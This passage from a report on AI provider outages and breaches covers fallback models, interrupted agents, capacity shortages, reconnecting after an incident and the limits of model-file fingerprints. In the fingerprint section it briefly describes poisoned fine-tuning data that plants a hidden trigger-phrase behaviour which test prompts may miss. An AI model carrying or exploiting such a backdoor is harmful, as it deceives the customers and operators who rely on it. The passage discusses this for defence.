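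The 42% may not be the share of organisations that use exactly one managed model. Wiz's accompanying chart plots the share of environments that use at least a given number of managed models. Its first value should be 100%, since every organisation that uses managed models has at least one, or 81% if Wiz counted all organisations. But the chart's axis ends at 50%, so either Wiz mislabelled the chart or the 42% measures something else. The figure also leaves out self-hosted models, which 63% of organisations have. Some of those could serve as a fallback, but 18% of the organisations that self-host have only models bundled with other companies' software.

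### Matching the fallback to the work

For the shop's help chat, a second provider is usually the best first choice, because staff can later correct a wrong answer about a parcel. If the second provider fails too, the application can look up a parcel's status and put it in a standard sentence without using a model. It can also offer saved answers to general questions and a contact form for everything else.

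Developers can wait longer for a coding agent to be restored, since they can still write code themselves. But the agent can read source code and change files, so a poor substitute model could do more damage there than in a chatbot. A company might use the second provider only for suggestions that a developer reviews, and pause unattended jobs unless the substitute has passed the same tests as the usual model.

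A clinic that uses a model to pick out urgent messages should have staff do this while the provider is cut off. If the messages were queued until service returned, the urgent ones would wait with the rest, and a weaker model might mark a message about a heart attack as routine. Ordinary software can move messages containing words like "chest pain" to the top, but somebody still has to read the others. The clinic's paperwork can wait in a queue.

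A company can often screen payments with fixed rules for a few hours. Suppose a model normally screens 1,000 payments an hour for fraud. The rules might approve 900 small payments by known customers and hold the other 100 for review. If one person can review 20 an hour, the company needs five reviewers. With only two, the backlog grows by 60 payments an hour. The rules should also limit each customer's total, or a thief could split a large payment into many small ones.

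### What changes when one model replaces another

The same model can behave differently at another host. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on an overall quality score and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Response times for the slowest requests differed by a factor of 2.9. These gaps are between extremes, so a customer moving between two typical hosts would probably see a smaller change. Chance may also explain part of the AIME gap, because the test has only 30 problems and 9.5 points is about three of them.

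The software that runs the model accounts for some of these differences. In tests for *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored ten points lower on school maths problems under Ollama than under the reference software. A company that falls back on a small model in Ollama could therefore lose quality from both the model and the software.

Systems with similar accuracy can give different answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, answers often differed between programs by more than the accuracy scores did. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of questions if they make their mistakes on different ones. An application built around one system's typical outputs may therefore fail, after a switch to the other, on cases that used to work.

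Switching to a different model requires more changes, starting with the prompts, which developers have adjusted until one particular model follows them reliably. Another model may add a polite sentence before the data that the application expects, causing the program that reads the answer to fail.

Tool formats can cause less noticeable errors. A model uses a tool by sending the application a structured request, such as "refund order 4471, amount 50". If the description of the refund tool doesn't say whether amounts are in dollars or cents, the old model may have used the right unit while the new one uses the wrong one and refunds a hundred times too much or too little. The request is valid in both cases, so the software reports no error.

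Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, varies even among hosts of the same open model, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). If a conversation is too long for the fallback, some applications drop the oldest part, which may state a customer's allergy or the rule that refunds need approval. Hosts in the study also charged similar prices for popular models but differed in speed, so a similar price is weak evidence of similar service.

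A fallback provider's safety filters can block too much or too little. A stricter fallback may refuse a nurse's question about drug doses. A host with no filter may let through material that the first provider blocked, and the application's developers may not know they relied on that filtering.

Finally, the data agreement with the first provider doesn't bind the second. The company has to settle where the second provider processes prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it may train on them. Given Notion's experience with Fireworks AI, the company should also check that the particular endpoint it will use follows those terms.

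Most of these problems produce answers that arrive on time and look normal. If a fallback is 4.8 points less accurate on 10,000 requests a day, about 480 more answers a day are wrong, and none of them appear on the error dashboard. Testing on made-up questions may miss this, because real requests contain spelling mistakes, odd attachments and long histories. If its data agreements allow it, a company can send copies of some real requests to the fallback each week and compare the answers. Fifty requests are too few, because if the usual model gets 92% right and the fallback 87%, the expected difference is only two or three answers.

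The people who use the application should take part in outage tests too. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to check whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers.

### Agents interrupted in mid-task

In an agent, a model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out, so an action may already be under way when the provider is cut off. If 500 agents are running and each spends one second in every 30 on an action, about 17 will be in the middle of one at that moment.

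Suppose a travel agency's AI agent reserves a flight, charges the customer's card and then books a hotel. If the provider is cut off after the charge but before the hotel booking, the customer has paid for a trip with no hotel. If the card company accepted the charge but the agent hadn't yet recorded it, the agent may charge the card again when it restarts. The agent may also have locked the customer's booking to stop other programs from changing it, and then the agency's staff can't complete it by hand.

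Checkpoints limit how much work is lost. After each step, the application saves what it has done and what remains in the agency's storage rather than the provider's. But a checkpoint can't show whether an action succeeded if the connection failed before the reply arrived, so each action needs to be safe to repeat. For a card charge, the agency creates a unique label, such as "trip 812, payment 1", and sends the same label on every retry. If the card company has already processed that label, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again. This works only if the card company supports such labels and keeps them longer than the interruption lasts.

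Locks should expire automatically, perhaps after five minutes. However, a slow agent may resume after its lock has expired and overwrite changes made by the next lock holder. The database can prevent this by numbering the locks in order and rejecting any change whose lock number is lower than the latest.

The application also needs a defined safe stopping state. For the travel agency, it might be that the customer has either a complete trip or a refund, and no lock remains. Ordinary code has to bring each booking to that state, because the agent can't do this without a model. For a coding agent, the safe state could be a separate, unmerged copy of the code, so that stopping after editing seven of twelve files does no harm.

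After a breach, staff should resume each agent from a checkpoint saved before the earliest time the intruder could have arrived, because an intruder who could alter the model's answers may have put a harmful step into any plan saved later. A person should review every action the agent took after that time. The replacement model should get a plain summary of the goal and the completed steps, since it may not be able to interpret the first model's internal notes or tool requests.

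Some agents will need a person to restart them. After an outage on 3 September 2026, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled its coding agent, Codex, from a phone might have to pair the phone again.

### When thousands of customers move at once

A fallback that works for one company may not work when all of a provider's customers need it at once. Suppose a provider with 20% of all traffic goes offline and its customers move to the remaining providers. Demand on those providers rises from 80 units to 100, or 1.25 times their usual load. If their spare capacity is 15% of their usual load, they can serve 80 × 1.15 = 92 units, so 8% of total demand goes unserved. They would need 25% spare capacity to serve everyone.

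The remaining providers have 12 spare units of capacity to meet 20 units of new demand. How they divide that capacity determines which applications go without.

| Rule | Existing customers served | Displaced customers served | Total unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares equally | 92% | 92% | 8 units |
| Existing customers first | 100% | 60% | 8 units |
| The same, and some displaced customers had reserved 5 units | 100% | 100% of those with a reservation, 47% of the rest | 8 units |
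| Existing customers first, and 4 spare units stand reserved but idle | 100% | 40% | 12 units |

A reservation protects its holder, but it adds capacity only if the provider uses the money to buy more machines. Reserved machines that sit idle make the shortage worse. Providers can avoid this by lending them out, on condition that the borrower gives them up within a minute or so when the holder needs them.

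For a single company, whether to reserve backup machines depends mostly on price. If a reservation costs $3,000 a month and reduces the hourly cost of running without the main provider from $8,000 to $2,000, it pays for itself when the company expects more than six hours of cut-offs a year. The company should check whether it is buying reserved machines or only priority for its requests. On the night of 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI slowed requests under its Priority Processing plan as well as ordinary ones for about two and a quarter hours (OpenAI, 2026).

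Providers should first serve requests where a delay could injure somebody, such as those from hospitals, then requests that people need to access their money or other essential services. Help chats and coding tools come next, and batch jobs last. Postponing batch jobs may be enough to resolve the shortage. If total demand is 100 units and batch jobs make up 10 of them, the remaining 90 fit within the 92 available.

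A provider can't tell from a prompt how urgent a request is, and customers have an incentive to call all their requests urgent. The provider could limit each customer's urgent requests to 10% of its normal traffic. A hospital might need a higher limit, which it and the provider should agree on before an emergency.

Retries can make a modest shortage much worse. Suppose every application retries a failed request up to three times, and the providers have room for only 92 of every 100 requests. Eight requests then fail all four attempts, which means each attempt fails about 53% of the time, since 0.53⁴ is about 0.08. Requests take almost two attempts on average, so traffic nearly doubles but no more requests succeed. If refusing a request also takes up machine time, the providers serve fewer than 92. Applications should wait longer after each failure, partly randomize the wait, and give up after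 one or two retries.

They also need a rule for when to switch. During the June fault, OpenAI's servers wrongly rejected Codex requests with error 429, the usual rate-limit error. A program that responds to 429 by slowing down would have kept waiting, even though its request rate hadn't caused the fault. The time since the last successful answer is a better trigger than specific error codes.

Clearing a backlog too fast can also cause a sudden loss of capacity. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI lost part of its model capacity for about 30 minutes when a scheduler ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once (OpenAI, 2026). Those were internal tasks, but a company that releases six hours of queued customer requests together could overload its fallback in a similar way.

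### Fallbacks that fail together

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages that overlapped for 93 minutes, by Ticong's calculation. The times below come from Ticong, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

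| Service | Period of errors (UTC) | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 to 17:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 16:15 or 16:55 (reports differ) | A routing error |

Nobody has established a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its network was working normally. Users also complained about Gemini, but CircleID notes that Google acknowledged no incident and that its cloud service history showed none.

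Claude and Grok have a known connection through a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes the site, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses under a May 2026 agreement covering all of the site's computing capacity. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" without naming them. An outage at the data centre could explain why errors began at both companies within minutes of each other, but Anthropic did not say that its problem was related.

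ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain that way. Some people on X guessed that Claude and Grok users had rushed to OpenAI and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. OpenAI's notices covered ChatGPT and Codex, not its API, so an application that fell back on the API may have kept working, while an employee who switched to ChatGPT from another chatbot was stuck.

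An outage on 23 July 2026 gives firmer evidence about shared dependencies, because OpenAI (2026) published the cause. Failed maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted network traffic in and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against flooding attacks then caused a second disruption. The problems, which also affected the API, lasted nearly seven hours in all. A customer whose second AI provider used the same supplier in that region could have lost both providers.

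Even a small overlap in what causes two providers to fail makes it much more likely that both are down at once. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each one's downtime, they are down together for about four and a half hours, which is roughly 20 times as long but still only about a tenth of the downtime with a single provider. Customers should ask a second provider which data centres, cloud regions and network suppliers it uses.

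## Restoring service and reconnecting customers

After a breach, the provider decides when it is fit to serve again, and each customer decides separately whether to reconnect. The application host Zeabur gave its customers good reason to make their own decision when, two days after its breach of 27 August 2026, it declined to claim that it had eliminated every risk. According to its status log, *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026), by 4 September Zeabur had finished its internal investigation, replaced the relevant credentials and confirmed that the affected systems were "currently secure".

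Forty days later an attacker got in again and reached more than 3.2 million stored variables. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that the attacker used long-lived administrator credentials, which Zeabur had stored in plain text. Joseph Perry of the security firm Arcova says Zeabur apparently failed to replace some of them after August, including tokens that had worked since January 2024. Zeabur thinks the attacker may have stolen them in the first breach, but nobody has confirmed this.

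### The provider's work before reopening

A provider should restore its service in this order:

1. Remove the intruder's access by stopping their programs, closing the way in and revoking every credential they could have copied.
2. Rebuild the affected machines from copies that predate the intrusion.
3. Issue new credentials, and install them only on rebuilt machines.
4. Compare model files and serving software with trusted fingerprints.
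5. Restore logs and alerts.
6. Admit customers' traffic in stages.

If staff install new credentials on a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder can steal those too. If they let traffic back in before logging works, they may not notice an intruder who is still in the system.

Patching a flaw doesn't stop an attacker who already has working credentials. Chatwoot, a customer-support software company, patched a flaw in the program that runs its blog but didn't replace credentials that might already have leaked, as Narayanan (2026) admitted in the company's incident report. An attacker with an API key added spam links to the blog's posts during an intrusion that lasted from May to September.

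Disabling credentials by issue date is easier to check than working from a list. If the intruder's access ended on 28 August, the provider can disable every internal credential issued up to that day, then test that none of them still works. This would have disabled Zeabur's tokens from January 2024, whether or not anybody remembered them. It will also break some forgotten jobs, but they are easier to repair while the service is still closed.

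A provider also has to check the dates of its backups. Jolyen (2026) reports in *DreamHost Confirms Customer Credentials Stolen in Months-Long Cyberattack* that intruders were inside the web host DreamHost from about 15 August to 23 October 2026. A backup of a compromised machine made on 1 October could have contained their changes. DreamHost rebuilt the affected service and had it running again on 27 October. A provider can usually reinstall programs from their original packages and take only data from backups, which avoids losing ten weeks of customers' work. Before reinstalling, it has to check the machines that build its software, because a compromised build system could put the intruder's code into every new copy.

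Extra security measures can interrupt a service. On 30 August, Zeabur's changes to its access rules broke its email, its GitHub features and the page for managing variables. If Zeabur had been readmitting customers at the same time, staff could have mistaken these faults for a new attack. SIFMA's *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025) recommends checking that no other change or incident under way could affect the restoration. SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, wrote the framework with a council that coordinates security across the financial sector.

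### What a matching fingerprint proves

A program computes a model file's fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, from every byte of the file, so changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A machine that reads two gigabytes a second can check a 140-gigabyte file, which holds 70 billion weights at two bytes each, in 70 seconds.

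The provider needs a reference fingerprint that somebody recorded before the intrusion and stored where the intruder couldn't replace it. For an open-weight model, it can often use one from the developer. A match proves only that the file on disk is identical to the file the fingerprint was taken from, so several other things could still be wrong.

| Remaining problem | Why the fingerprint still matches | Further check |
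|---|---|---|
| The reference itself came from an altered file | The two copies contain the same alteration | Use a reference from the model's developer or an offline copy |
| Somebody tampered with the training data | The model was already harmful when staff recorded its fingerprint | Compare the data with the customer's own copy |
| The server is running something else | The file on disk is intact, but memory holds an older copy or an altered adapter | Restart from a rebuilt machine, and fingerprint adapters and settings too |
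| The serving software changes the answers | That software is not part of the model file | Fingerprint the software as well |
| The intruder copied the model | Copying a file doesn't change it | Search the access logs |

A fingerprint mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. Providers often convert weights to a smaller number format to make a model run faster, and the converted file has a different fingerprint. Providers therefore need a reference fingerprint for each version they serve.

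Fine-tuned models are the hardest to confirm as safe. Suppose an intruder had access to the provider's systems from 6 to 20 October, and a customer's adapter finished training on the 10th. The provider recorded the adapter's fingerprint that day and the file still matches, but the intruder could have changed the training examples on the 9th. Retraining the adapter and comparing fingerprints won't show whether this happened, because two runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. The customer can return to a version from before 6 October, or check the training examples and train a new adapter. Test prompts can reveal that a server is running the wrong model, but they are unlikely to expose a hidden behaviour that only one rare phrase triggers.

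### How finance and health care reconnect

Banks, hospitals and their suppliers have had to work out in public how to reconnect to a company after a cyberattack. On 31 January 2023 the software company ION, whose programs process derivatives trades, shut off access to some services after hackers seized its servers. The outage affected 42 clients. They included about a fifth of the firms that clear trades through the exchange group CME, according to *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. The outage also left a backlog of data, and the US derivatives regulator was still catching up on a key weekly report more than a month later (Insurance Journal, 2023).

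On 8 November 2023, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, the US brokerage arm of China's largest bank. BNY Mellon, which settles trades in US government bonds, disconnected the brokerage. The brokerage had to send trade details to other firms by messenger on a USB stick, and for a time it owed BNY $9 billion. According to press reports, BNY was waiting for an outside security firm's assurance before reconnecting, so the brokerage could not end its isolation just by repairing its own machines.

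Health care had a longer disconnection in 2024. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between US insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. UnitedHealth took Change's systems offline on 21 February after finding ransomware. The American Hospital Association advised hospitals to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs Change, until an independent party judged it safe. UnitedHealth's chief executive later told Congress that staff had replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data-centre network.

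UnitedHealth restored services in stages, starting with electronic prescribing on 7 March and its payments platform on 15 March. On 18 March it began releasing medical-claims software to customers, and promised third-party attestations before those services went live. The claims clearing house did not fully recover until November.

SIFMA's reconnection framework, first published in 2020, divides the work into five phases: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from the G7 countries, has adopted the same phases. Both groups' guidance is voluntary and leaves each client firm to decide for itself. Under both, a firm's security staff may disconnect a supplier in an emergency, but the business side normally decides when to reconnect, after hearing from security staff about the remaining risk. This leaves the decision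 to the people who most want the service back. A company could guard against this by requiring its head of security to put the remaining risk in writing before anyone reconnects.

### Conditions for reconnecting

SIFMA's framework doesn't mention AI models, but its phases suit an inference provider with a few additions. A customer could set these six conditions.

| Condition | What the provider has to show |
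|---|---|
| Cause known | How the intruder got in, and a test that the same route now fails |
| Scope closed | Which of the customer's data, models and credentials the intruder could reach, with no open questions about them |
| Credentials new | No credential from before the cut-off still works on either side |
| Outside attestation | A signed statement of what an independent investigator examined and what remains unfinished |
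| Agreed monitoring | Logs that the customer can read, including access by the provider's staff, and a named person to call |
| A tested way to cut again | A drill on the new connection before any sensitive data crosses it |

Providers sometimes reopen before they can meet the first condition. In July 2026 Progress Software disabled some accounts on its file-sharing service ShareFile after a "credible external security threat" to the servers on which customers store their files. According to Help Net Security's *Security threat prompts Progress to disable ShareFile accounts* (2026), the company was reportedly restoring accounts before it had confirmed the cause, while asking customers to keep those servers off. Reopening this early is reasonable if the suspect part is separate from the rest of the service.

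The scope condition needs a firm answer because early statements can be wrong. On 27 November 2026, the password manager pCloud Pass reported that attackers had exposed a small number of email addresses, and assured users that their data was not compromised. Help Net Security's *pCloud Pass breach reached deeper than first disclosed* (2026) describes a later notice in which the company confirmed that the attackers could also see encrypted copies of users' stored passwords. A customer who had reconnected after the first statement would not have known everything that had been exposed. A provider can say whether investigators have examined every system that held the customer's data, though it cannot promise that they will never find anything more.

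An attestation should cover the provider's response and recovery as well as the cause. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* suggests including evidence that the provider contained and removed the threat, restored its main systems and tested the repairs. SIFMA says the attestation should be signed by the person accountable for security or operations at the breached company, or by an outside incident-response firm. The outside firm's full forensic report usually comes too late for the decision to reconnect, and SIFMA says most firms don't consider it necessary.

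The provider normally chooses and pays the investigator, so a customer should ask what the investigator examined. When Zeabur declared its systems secure, an independent firm was still reviewing its incident report. A firm can confirm that a report describes an attack correctly without searching for every credential the attacker could use to return. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) says that clients' procedures may include "effective challenge" of the attestation. For example, a large customer might ask to question the investigator and share the answers with smaller customers.

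Both frameworks recommend small test transactions before normal business resumes, first on a test system and then in production outside working hours. An AI customer can similarly send invented prompts using a new key with a low spending limit. If the answers are close enough to those it saved before the breach, it can move on to real requests without personal data. Stored files and fine-tuning come later. If the provider still needs a credential for the customer's own systems, the customer supplies it last, because an intruder could do the most damage with it.

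### How much a quiet trial proves

A provider can reconnect a few customers first and watch for signs that the intruder is still there. But in a small trial, no signs may appear even if the intruder remains.

Suppose a remaining intruder visibly touches each readmitted customer with a probability of 0.1% a day, independently of the others. With n customers over d days, the chance of seeing at least one sign is

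1 − 0.999^(n × d)

A one-day trial would reveal the intruder 9.5% of the time with 100 customers and 63% of the time with 1,000. To reach 95%, the provider needs about 3,000 customer-days, such as 100 customers for a month or 1,000 customers for three days.

The table follows a provider that starts with a 20% chance that the intruder is still inside and sees nothing suspicious at any stage.

| Stage | Total customer-days | Chance that an intruder would have shown by now | Remaining chance of an intruder |
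|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers for two days | 200 | 18% | 17% |
| 500 customers for three days | 1,700 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 2,000 customers for two days | 5,700 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The first stage barely changes the estimate, so two days of a pilot without problems should not reassure anyone. The stage can still reveal ordinary faults before they affect thousands of customers.

The figures in the last row are too optimistic because an intruder may stay inactive for the whole week. In Wiz's two cases, the thieves waited four and seven days before using stolen keys heavily. The formula also depends on alerts detecting the contact, and Zeabur's alerts missed the August attack.

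Decoys can make a small trial more informative. The provider adds 900 invented customers to the 100 real ones and gives each invented customer a stored AI key that no real program uses. Any attempt to use one of those keys is a clear sign of theft. If the intruder can't tell the decoys from the real customers, the one-day trial detects as much as one with 1,000 real customers while exposing only 100.

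Organizations have no agreed rule for choosing which real customers to reconnect first. Financial firms tend to start with the partners that matter most to the market. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, started with the lowest technical risk. On 20 October 2026, it shut down the shared hosting service on which volunteers run tools for its projects, because of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The volunteers maintain their own software, so the foundation couldn't guarantee that everyone had updated. Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) sets out a plan to restore one group of tools that don't use PHP first and the others later. Popular tools that fight vandalism also had to wait.

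Starting with low-risk customers limits the harm if something goes wrong, but it also makes the trial a weaker test, because an intruder looking for AI keys may ignore a customer who has none. This is another reason to use decoys, which the provider can make look as valuable as it likes.

### The surge when service returns

A repaired service can fail again when everything restarts at once. In the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, most regions recovered within two hours, according to Cyber Security News, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

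The delay came from Service Control, the permission checker whose crash had caused the outage. As its many copies restarted in that region, they overloaded the database table they all used. Google's report, which Ventrata reproduced, calls this a "herd effect". Engineers had to slow the restarts and move some of the load to other databases.

A surge can stop a recovery completely. Suppose 600 servers start at once, and each must load 10,000 permission records from a database that can supply 100,000 records a second. Loading them all should take one minute. But if each server times out after ten seconds and starts again, and the database shares its capacity equally, each will have loaded only about 1,700 records by then, and none will ever finish. If the provider instead starts one server each second, each loads its records in a tenth of a second, and all 600 are ready in ten minutes.

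Google said that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and randomly varies the wait. The variation keeps programs that failed together from all retrying at once.

Customers also cause a surge when they reconnect, because their applications have saved up work. For example, a provider with 10,000 customers might normally use 60% of its capacity and have already readmitted 2,000 customers in the trial above. If each of the other 8,000 briefly sends three times its usual traffic, admitting them all at once would take the load to 156% of capacity. Admitting them in three equal groups, and waiting for each to settle before admitting the next, would keep the peaks to 60%, 76% and 92%.

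Logins can be a bottleneck too. After pCloud signed out all its users, at least one complained that the codes for logging back in weren't arriving. The company fixed the problem without saying what had caused it, but a provider that plans to end every session should test whether its login system can handle everyone returning at once.

New security checks are another risk on reopening day, because many have never handled real traffic. Google acknowledged in its report, quoted by Willison (2025), that the code that crashed Service Control had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few customers at a time. A provider could put each new check behind its own flag and enable it during the trial. An intruder should not be able to use the flag to switch the check off, so changing the flag should require the same approval as reopening a connection.

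### Returning early or waiting

Each extra day of waiting costs the customer money, but reconnecting too soon risks a second breach. Suppose a customer would lose $5 million if it reconnected while an intruder was still inside the provider. It estimates a 20% chance that the intruder is still there today, and expects a week-long outside investigation to reduce that chance to 5%. Waiting for the investigation would then reduce the customer's expected loss from a breach by 15% of $5 million, or $750,000.

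A company that loses $8,000 an hour without the provider would lose $1.34 million by waiting a week, so it should return now. A company with a good fallback might lose only $2,000 an hour, or $336,000 over the week, and should wait. The break-even point is about $4,500 an hour. The G7 group also notes that robust contingency plans reduce the pressure to reconnect hastily.

These sums change if the investigator isn't available for weeks. On 29 October 2026, the security firm Sygnia turned away several hacked companies, as many as it had turned away between January and June. This comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in breaches that month, often between 30% and 100%, and Palo Alto Networks described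 an "acute capacity crunch".

The shortage wasn't uniform. Sophos and Huntress counted about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. A provider that Sygnia turned away might therefore have found help elsewhere, though not necessarily from a firm its customers trusted.

If the wait grows from one week to three, the break-even point falls to about $1,500 an hour, and even the company with the good fallback should return before the investigation ends. SIFMA suggests that suppliers keep a relationship with a second incident-response firm in case the first has no staff available or the suppliers' clients lose confidence in it. A provider that can't find any outside firm could offer a statement from its own head of security and let a few customers' security teams inspect the evidence. This would be weaker than an independent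 investigation but better than asking customers to trust the provider without evidence.

A customer can also reconnect only part of its work. If it sends only requests without personal data and gives the provider no files or credentials, a second breach might cost $500,000 rather than $5 million. Waiting a week for the investigation is then worth only $75,000, or about nine hours of losses at $8,000 an hour. The customer could reconnect those requests immediately and keep the rest on its fallback.

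The provider has more reason to reopen early, because customers bear much of the loss if the intruder returns. It may also believe it has fixed the problem when it has closed only one way in. Fireworks AI had been replacing credentials since its first breach, but the second came through a cloud host instead.

### When the provider doesn't come back

Zeabur never restored service permanently. On 19 October 2026, days after the second breach, it announced that it would close. It planned to start shutting down services on 1 December and turn off the last servers by 31 December. The October breach had exposed 321,810 accounts, and Cybernews counts only seven employees on the company's website. Its founder, Yuanlin Lin, also blamed a system that had become too complex to maintain, so the breaches may not have been the only cause of the closure.

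On 17 November, an attacker used stolen login credentials to break into Rackspace Spot, which sold cheap cloud capacity by auction. A customer told Rackspace about the breach a day later. Within days, Rackspace decided to close the service and gave customers until 8 December to leave, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). Rackspace revoked the affected credentials and removed the programs the attacker had started, but customers who waited for normal service to resume would have lost some of the time they had to move.

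A customer may also decide to leave a provider that has recovered. It then has to adapt prompts, test answers, move data and perhaps pay for reserved GPUs it no longer uses. Fine-tuned models can be the largest obstacle. A customer that fine-tuned an open-weight model may be able to take the adapter if the old provider allows downloads, but one that fine-tuned a closed model usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

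Suppose switching providers costs $300,000 and the new provider charges $60,000 a year more, for a total of $480,000 over three years. If a breach would cost the customer $5 million, the move pays for itself over that period when it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by about 3.2 percentage points. Whether it does depends on the new provider's actual security, which the customer may know little about. A provider that has just rebuilt its systems under outside inspection could be safer than a rival that nobody has examined.

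The longer a customer has used a fallback, the cheaper it is to stay there. After a month, it has already spent much of the $300,000 on adapting its prompts and fixing the worst faults, and returning would cost money too. It could make the fallback its main provider and keep the old one as a spare for requests without sensitive data, so that it doesn't depend entirely on one company.

Customers who switch hosts in a hurry can bring stolen credentials with them. After the October attack, Zeabur told users to replace every stored password and key, even those they had already replaced in August. A customer who copied its settings file straight to another platform would have copied the stolen keys too.
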